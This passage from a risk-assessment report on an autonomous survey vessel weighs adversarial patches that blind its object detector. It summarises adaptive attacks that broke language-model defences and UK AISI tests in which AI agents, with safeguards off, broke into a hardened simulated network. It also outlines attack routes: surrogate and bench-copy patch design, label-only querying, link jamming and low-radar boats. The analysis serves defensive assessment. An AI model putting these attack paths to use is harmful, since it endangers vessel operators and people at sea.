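Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, start from the opposite assumption, that the attacker knows how a defence works, adapts to it and has plenty of computing power. They tested 12 defences meant to stop people from manipulating language models. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. Two defences had let through as little as 1 per cent of a fixed set of attacks, but let through over 95 per cent of the adapted ones.

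Language models are very different from ship detectors, but Nasr and colleagues note that researchers also regularly break published defences for image models against adversarial examples, using variants of known attacks. For example, Fu and colleagues broke a defence called AAA by reversing the direction of a search.

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate whether a defence is effective from how hard it is to break. Nasr and colleagues write that they study only effectiveness. A feasibility rating is about difficulty, so their results don't justify scoring every attack path as easy. It would still be a mistake to skip their kind of test because access looks difficult.

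Disagreement remains over access. An owner can't prove that nobody has copied a model file, and the conditions behind a low score can change within hours. The Saildrones in the Red Sea were operating until an Iranian crew lifted them aboard. From then on, anything still running on them could have served as a copy for bench testing. The realists are right that such an event is uncommon and that most attackers would choose an easier method, but the other side is also right that the detector should not depend on it never happening.

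### Using both in one assessment

A tester can keep the two approaches apart by measuring the detector's weakness with generous access and scoring the access separately. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access that fit a detector well: full knowledge of the model, queries that return scores, and queries that return only the final output. A test of the Bauza could run as follows:

1. Give the red team the model and let it design the best patch it can. Print the patch and show it to the camera from several distances. If it fails, weaker attackers have little prospect of doing better with the same design, although another team might still find a patch that works.
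2. Repeat the search with scores only, then with labels only, then with a surrogate and no queries. The differences show how much protection the owner gets from secrecy.
3. Score each route to that access by attack potential, and note the assumption behind every score that keeps a path difficult.
4. Check those assumptions. A day spent recording the boat's data at each point where they pass from one network to another would show whether any of them travel unencrypted. A colleague without a key could try to reach the Yellow Tin.

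The second step would have taken the Plymouth team little effort, because it already held the model and could have run a label-only search on it in the laboratory without assuming anything about an outsider's access. The result would have replaced the least certain number in the calculation, which is how many queries this detector withstands when the attacker sees no scores.

The result of one half of the assessment should not affect the result of the other. A patch that works with full access to the model does not make the vessel easier to query from a motorboat, and a weak detector is still weak when the model is hard to reach.

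### What capable AI agents change

The expertise score assumes that a person must have the skill. AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, weaken that assumption. The best recent evidence is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It reports a test on a simulated company network, not a ship, and the network had no active defenders.

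AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and did not deliberately leave a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, work that the rating method would assign to an expert.

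*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the conditions that made the task easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automatic protection ran on the computers, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker or test them on anything like designing an adversarial patch.

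A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers. This supports Nasr and colleagues' argument about access. Specialists had built the network to be secure, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped to review its design, yet the mistake gave the attacker a better starting position than anyone intended. A university department that maintains a survey boat should expect its own assumptions to be wrong at least as often.

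Suppose, then, that an agent lets a proficient person do an expert's computer work, and do it within a week. The ratings change as follows:

| Path | Before | With an agent | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching movements | 38, very low | 35, very low | the dropouts still set the pace |
| Intercepted link | 33, very low | 28, very low | the crew still has to show every pattern |
| Bench copy | 11, high | 10, high | the attacker still has to get the copy |
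| Bench copy with protected hardware | 26, very low | 18 to 21, medium or low | the work still needs special equipment |
| Surrogate | 11, high | 7, high | the patch may still fail to transfer |

Expertise can contribute at most 8 points, so even an agent that made all skill unnecessary would leave the first path at 32. No program can make the satellite link fail more often or make the weather sunny. The surrogate path is almost entirely computer work, so the agent removes most of the doubt about its rating. In the pessimistic case with six months of work, that path was rated medium at 14 points. The lower expertise score alone reduces the total to 11, which makes the rating high again.

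The protected bench copy has a range of scores because little is known about agents and hardware. Lowering only the expertise gives 21 points, and also lowering the time from six months to one gives 18. Lowering only the expertise is easier to defend, because disturbing a chip's supply voltage, as the researchers did with the Tesla computer, requires physical work with instruments.

If an agent could break into the developers' cloud account, it could also copy the model file without anyone going near the boat.

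Attackers currently use agents in less sophisticated ways. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen more of these attacks since September 2026, but that they exploit familiar weaknesses. The tools work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that this may change. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, but thinks it is unlikely to change their goals much.

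These observations fit the claim of Apruzzese and colleagues that attackers choose the method that requires the least money and effort. But their argument depends on how much each method requires, and that is changing quickly. In April 2026 a model completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time. By December two models had broken into the hardened simulated network. An expertise score from 2023 reflects the skills an attacker needed to have or hire then, and it is already too high for the parts of an attack that run on a computer.

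## Using the rating in the vessel's risk assessment

A feasibility rating describes how easily an attacker could make and display a patch that fools the detector. The vessel's owner also needs to know how likely the deception is to cause an accident, and how bad the accident would be.

### From a missed detection to a collision

Suppose an attacker wants the 2023 Bauza to run into a boat that carries a patch. All of the following have to happen:

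1. The attacker obtains a patch that works on the detector.
2. The link to shore fails, and the dropout protection module takes control.
3. A boat displaying the patch lies in the Bauza's path.
4. The detector reports nothing during the whole approach.
5. No other sensor stops the Bauza.
6. The link stays down until it is too late for an operator to act.
7. Nobody moves the other boat out of the way.
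8. The impact injures someone or damages something.

The feasibility rating covers steps 1 to 4, and severity enters at step 8. The steps between them are the remaining barriers.

The 2023 Bauza lacked some of these barriers. The module used only the front camera, so no other sensor could have stopped the boat. The fallback state gave no extra protection because the boat loitered only when the detector reported an object, so a patch that hid the other boat would also have prevented the fallback. However, the module stopped for anything it detected, so a buoy or yacht detected in the background would have stopped the Bauza even if the patch had worked perfectly.

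The operator may still get a chance to act. At 3 knots, the Bauza takes about 65 seconds to cover 100 metres. If the link returns in that time, the operator can see the other boat in the video, with or without a box around it, and stop the Bauza. Anyone on the other boat also has that time to move out of the way.

The energy of the moving boat gives a rough idea of the severity:

$$E=\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2.$$

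A 1,400-kilogram vessel at 3 knots (1.54 metres a second) has about 1.7 kilojoules of kinetic energy, similar to a small car at walking pace. A collision would barely affect a steel ship but could badly hurt a swimmer or kayaker. A 10,000-tonne ship at 12 knots has about 190 megajoules, more than 100,000 times as much. If both vessels used the same detector and module, the attack would be equally feasible against either, and only the severity would differ.

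### Why an attacker is not a failure rate

Engineers usually describe accidental failures by how often they occur. Suppose that the Bauza's link is down 2 per cent of the time, that another vessel lies in its path during 1 per cent of that time, and that the detector misses 5 per cent of such vessels. These figures are only illustrative. The chance that, at a given moment, the boat is heading unaided for a vessel it has not detected is

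$$0.02\times0.01\times0.05=0.00001,$$

or one in 100,000. An attacker can wait for a dropout and then put a boat in the way, so the first two numbers become 1. If the patch works throughout one approach in five, the chance per attempt is 0.2, which is 20,000 times higher. The accidental figure was low because three unlikely things had to coincide, and the attacker can arrange two of them.

Attackers also respond to defences. A pump does not start failing more often because someone has repaired the engine, but an attacker who finds every copy of the detector locked away may turn to a surrogate. The difficulty of causing a collision is therefore the difficulty of the easiest path,

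$$S_{\text{collision}}=\min_{p}S_p,$$

where $S_p$ is the attack-potential total for path $p$. For the four paths scored earlier, the minimum is 11. Locking up the copies makes the bench-copy path harder, but the minimum stays at 11 because the surrogate path also scores 11.

Counts of past attacks are a poor substitute for a failure rate. iTrust, SUTD (2023), a cybersecurity research centre in Singapore, cites a Naval Dome report on attacks against operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The count rose from 50 in 2017 to 120 in 2018 and 310 in 2019. (The centre calls this a 900 per cent increase, but the increase from 50 to 310 is 520 per cent.) An assessor who had used the 2017 count as an annual rate would have underestimated the 2019 count by a factor of six.

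Attacks are hard to compare with engine failures and fires, which compete for the same budget, because attacks don't have frequencies and the others do. The owner can record separately how an attempt would probably go and how likely anyone is to make one. Engineers can judge the first, but the second depends on who might want to harm the vessel, which the navy probably knows better than the university.

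### Writing the assumptions beside the rating

A low rating is useful only if the next reader can tell when it no longer applies. "Very low: too many queries needed" doesn't give that reader a condition to check. A better entry would be "Very low, provided that the module stops for every detection and waits for the link to return", with the name of the person who checked this and the date.

The commercial navigation system ordered for the Bauza in 2025 could change the rating. If its collision avoidance steers the boat all the time, an attacker watching the boat's movements is no longer limited to one detection per dropout. In the best conditions for the attacker, a search of 2,000 queries with 17 looks each would take 118 days instead of more than 15 years. An assessor would then have to score the elapsed time again and check whether "very low" still holds, but would have no reason to do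 so if they had kept only the rating.

### Two sample entries

To turn feasibility and severity into a single risk level, an owner needs a matrix. This one is illustrative, with 5 as the highest risk:

| Severity | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sample entries below are for the Bauza with its 2023 detector. They rate the collision "major" because it could seriously injure one or two people but is unlikely to sink a ship.

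| | Querying the vessel in operation | Querying a bench copy |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | An outsider shows objects to the camera at sea and learns the results from the boat's movements or the link | Someone runs the detector undisturbed and uses it to design a patch |
| Assumptions | The boat stops for any detection and waits for the link; the data stay encrypted all the way to the ROC (not yet checked); no insider passes on scores; operators would notice repeated displays | Copies exist on the Bauza, the Yellow Tin, the developers' computers and the cloud account; an outsider could get time alone with one; anyone who starts the computer can read the scores |
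| Feasibility | Very low; low if the link is readable and nobody notices the displays | High |
| Consequence | Collision during a dropout with a boat that carries the patch: major | The same: major |
| Risk before new controls | 1, or 2 if those assumptions fail | 4 |
| Custody | Keep visitors away from the ROC screens | List every copy, lock it away and wipe retired computers |
| Link encryption | Encrypt from the boat to the ROC and test it by recording the traffic | No effect |
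| Withheld scores | Leave scores out of recordings and published video | Hide scores from anyone without a key |
| Independent sensors | Let radar stop the boat without confirmation from the camera | The same |
| Remaining risk | 1 | 3 with all copies locked away; 1 if the hardware resists attack and hides its outputs, or 2 to 3 against an attacker with a capable AI agent |
| Reopen if | The boat's response to detections changes, outputs become public or the link changes | A copy is lost, the detector goes on sale or another vessel receives it |

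Both entries have the same severity because the damage doesn't depend on how the attacker designed the patch, so the difference in risk comes entirely from feasibility.

A complete register would need a third entry, for a patch designed on a surrogate. Custody, encryption and withheld scores do little against that path, because the attacker never touches the vessel, its data or its detector. Radar helps against all three paths because it acts after the attacker has made the patch. Slowing the boat during a dropout also helps in every case. Halving the speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter and gives the link twice as long to return, although a slower boat is harder to steer in a current. If the university could afford only one new control, radar that can stop the boat would be better than a stronger lock.

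The remaining-risk figures leave out the benefit of radar because radar breaks the chain at step 5, after the steps that the feasibility rating covers. To include it, an assessor has to rate the whole path to a collision, including getting past the radar. That may take little work, since an attacker can choose a small inflatable or wooden boat, which reflects radar weakly.

AIS adds little protection because the attacker can leave the transmitter off. IMO (2026) has adopted rules, expected to take effect on 1 January 2028, that allow ships to use a more secure successor, the VHF data exchange system. Its authentication makes false ships harder to create, but it can't reveal a boat that transmits nothing.

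### Events that reopen an entry

Four kinds of event could make the ratings out of date:

- A vessel or its computer leaves the owner's custody. The owner should reopen the entry even if the equipment comes back, since the captors may have copied the model. Retraining the detector would only partly undo the loss.
- The detector goes on sale, or the owner replaces it with a product that others can buy. The second case may already apply to the Bauza, since its new navigation system is commercial. If that system has a perception model, an attacker could buy a copy, and locking up the university's own copies would do little to stop them.
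- Somebody publishes outputs. A few screenshots hardly matter, but the owner should check any long video with boxes and scores before releasing it.
- Other vessels receive the same model. Each one is another copy to lose, and a patch that works on one will probably work on all of them.

The effect of sharing a model is easy to underestimate. If each of $n$ vessels has a yearly chance $p$ of falling into the wrong hands, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

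$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 2 per cent, the chance of at least one capture is 2 per cent for one vessel, 11 per cent for six and 64 per cent for fifty. These figures still assume that capture is random. An attacker looking for a copy would choose the vessel with the weakest protection, so the worst-guarded vessel in a fleet matters more than the fleet average.

The entries also need a review date, because some changes produce no event the owner would notice. For example, nobody will tell the university when a new AI agent becomes good enough to do an attacker's work.

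### The status and scope of the MASS Code

The planned binding version of the MASS Code would enter into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called that date unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The working group accepted that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption.

Before then, governments and companies are to try out the voluntary Code in an "experience-building phase". In May 2026, the working group ran out of time to plan this phase. The committee's next session is due to run from 14 to 18 December, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). The draft instructions for that session include a reporting template and specifications for a data repository. If the template had a field for suspected interference with a vessel's perception, it could begin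 to fill the gap in incident records.

The Code could apply to a vessel of the Bauza's size, because the resolution adopting it invites governments to apply it, as far as practicable, to autonomous ships of less than 500 gross tonnage. But the Code excludes naval and other non-commercial government ships, so the university can use it only as a model for its own assessment.

### What the Code asks of an assessor

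The adopted text never mentions artificial intelligence, machine learning or attacks on trained models, although IMO announced the Code as a way to bring "AI-enabled" ships into service. One reason may be that the drafters intended the Code to be "technology neutral". It sets goals for functions such as navigation and leaves the choice of technology to the designer.

Chapter 7 lists the hazards that a risk assessment should cover, including loss of function, cyber incidents, software failure, component damage, and random, systematic and systemic hazards. A break-in to copy the model would clearly be a cyber incident. A patch on a hull is harder to classify, because nobody has entered a computer, no component has broken and the software has processed the image as designed. An assessor could follow the list and still omit the patch, so the owner should add it by name. The Code allows this,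 because the owner and the flag state's authority agree on the format of the assessment.

Several provisions bear directly on the sample entries:

| Part of the entry | Relevant provision in IMO's MASS Code |
|---|---|
| Custody | Ways to detect physical intrusion, attacks on the ship and cyber intrusion (chapter 12) |
| Link encryption | Authenticated senders, unaltered data and measures to protect data in transit (chapter 17) |
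| Withheld scores | None; operators need enough information to check the system's outputs (chapter 10) |
| Independent sensors | Independent layers of protection, in proportion to the risk (chapter 7) |
| Fallback state | A risk assessment of each fallback state, and more than one if necessary (chapter 8) |
| Unauthorised access | Measures against cyber risks on the ship and in the ROC (section 9.8) |
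| Testing | Trials with "incorrect and unexpected inputs" (annex 1) |

The provision on layers applies to the main weakness of the 2023 module. Under Chapter 7, designers should consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, not just single failures. A patch is such an event for the Bauza because it disables both object detection and the fallback state that depends on detection. The provision on testing comes closest to requiring adversarial tests. A red team could use it to justify showing a printed patch to the camera, but a manufacturer could also satisfy it by testing with corrupted files and blank frames.

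### Where the Code and the controls pull apart

Withholding scores conflicts with the Code's provisions on records. Under Section 9.10, logs should be detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions, and owners should keep them for at least 30 days. An investigator would need the detector's scores to find out why it missed a boat, but the same logs would help a thief. One solution is to encrypt each log entry on board with a public key and keep the matching private key ashore. Someone who captured the vessel then couldn't read earlier entries, although they could still query the detector if they could run it.

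Dropouts cause a larger problem. Under chapter 8, a human master should be able to intervene when necessary, and the ship should be able to notify its operators when it enters a fallback state. The 2023 module takes over only when the link is down, so the operators can't intervene and the boat can't notify them that it has begun to loiter. A second link through another network, even one that carried only short messages, would help with both. Under chapter 17, connectivity should survive any single failure. According to IMO's report, some participants in the May session thought the Code still did not address connectivity well enough and called for an analysis of network capacity.

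Chapter 12 also says that if a security incident cuts the ship's communications, the ship should enter a suitable fallback state and stay there until it has a secure link again. This rule would make an attack harder. The Bauza's module responds to every dropout in the same way and carries on if it detects nothing, so an attacker who jammed the link could create the conditions for using a patch. If the module stopped the boat whenever it detected signs of jamming, the attacker could delay the boat but would find it harder to cause a collision.

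The Code's rule for repeating a risk assessment is narrower than the list of reopening events above. Under section 6.4.2, the owner repeats the affected part of the assessment when changed assumptions, systems or equipment alter the concept of operations, the document that describes the ship and how it works. The Code gives the example of adding a second vessel to the same ROC. New radar would probably qualify as well. But if thieves took the Yellow Tin, or a company began selling the detector, the feasibility of an attack would change while the Bauza operated exactly as before. Read literally, the rule would not require a new assessment in either case, so owners need to put such events in the register themselves.

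### Other maritime cyber guidance

The MASS Code leaves much of the detail on cybersecurity to other documents. For protecting data in transit, it refers to IMO's guidelines on maritime cyber risk management. The Code's footnotes cite the third revision of these guidelines, but the committee approved a fourth at the same session at which it adopted the Code, so an owner who follows the footnotes should check for the newer version. The change was small, and IMO describes it as a new reference to guidelines on emerging technologies from the International Association of Ports and Harbors (IAPH).

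The Code also cites two requirements from IACS, the association of classification societies, which set technical standards for ships. E26 covers the cyber resilience of the whole ship, and E27 covers that of the systems and equipment on board. The distinction is useful for the sample entries. Someone who reads the Bauza's link or enters its network exploits the connections between its systems, which concern the whole ship. A bench copy is equipment that has left the ship, so the Bauza's firewall can't protect it and any protection has to be built into the unit itself.

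The guidelines by iTrust, SUTD are closer to the subject because they mention that some AI models on autonomous ships are susceptible to adversarial attacks. They cover uncrewed ships that people control from shore. iTrust thought that existing guidance gave engineers and inspectors too little help in identifying threats and choosing practical defences. It examined the control centre, the communications, the ship's controller and the navigation system, and produced a checklist with several levels of security. Researchers from Plymouth were among those who commented on the work.

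The centre's risk method uses ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques. The method suits an intruder who enters the onboard network and submits images to the detector. It is less suited to a patch on a passing boat, which involves no intrusion, so an assessor would probably have to add that attack path separately.

iTrust, SUTD, also states in its guidelines that ships like the Bauza cannot judge when their own automation is failing and return control to a person, so they depend on operators to watch for problems. The MASS Code sets a higher standard, that an autonomous system should detect whether it is still within the conditions it was designed for. During a dropout, the 2023 module met neither requirement, because it had no check for glare or salt on the lens and no operator could see the video.
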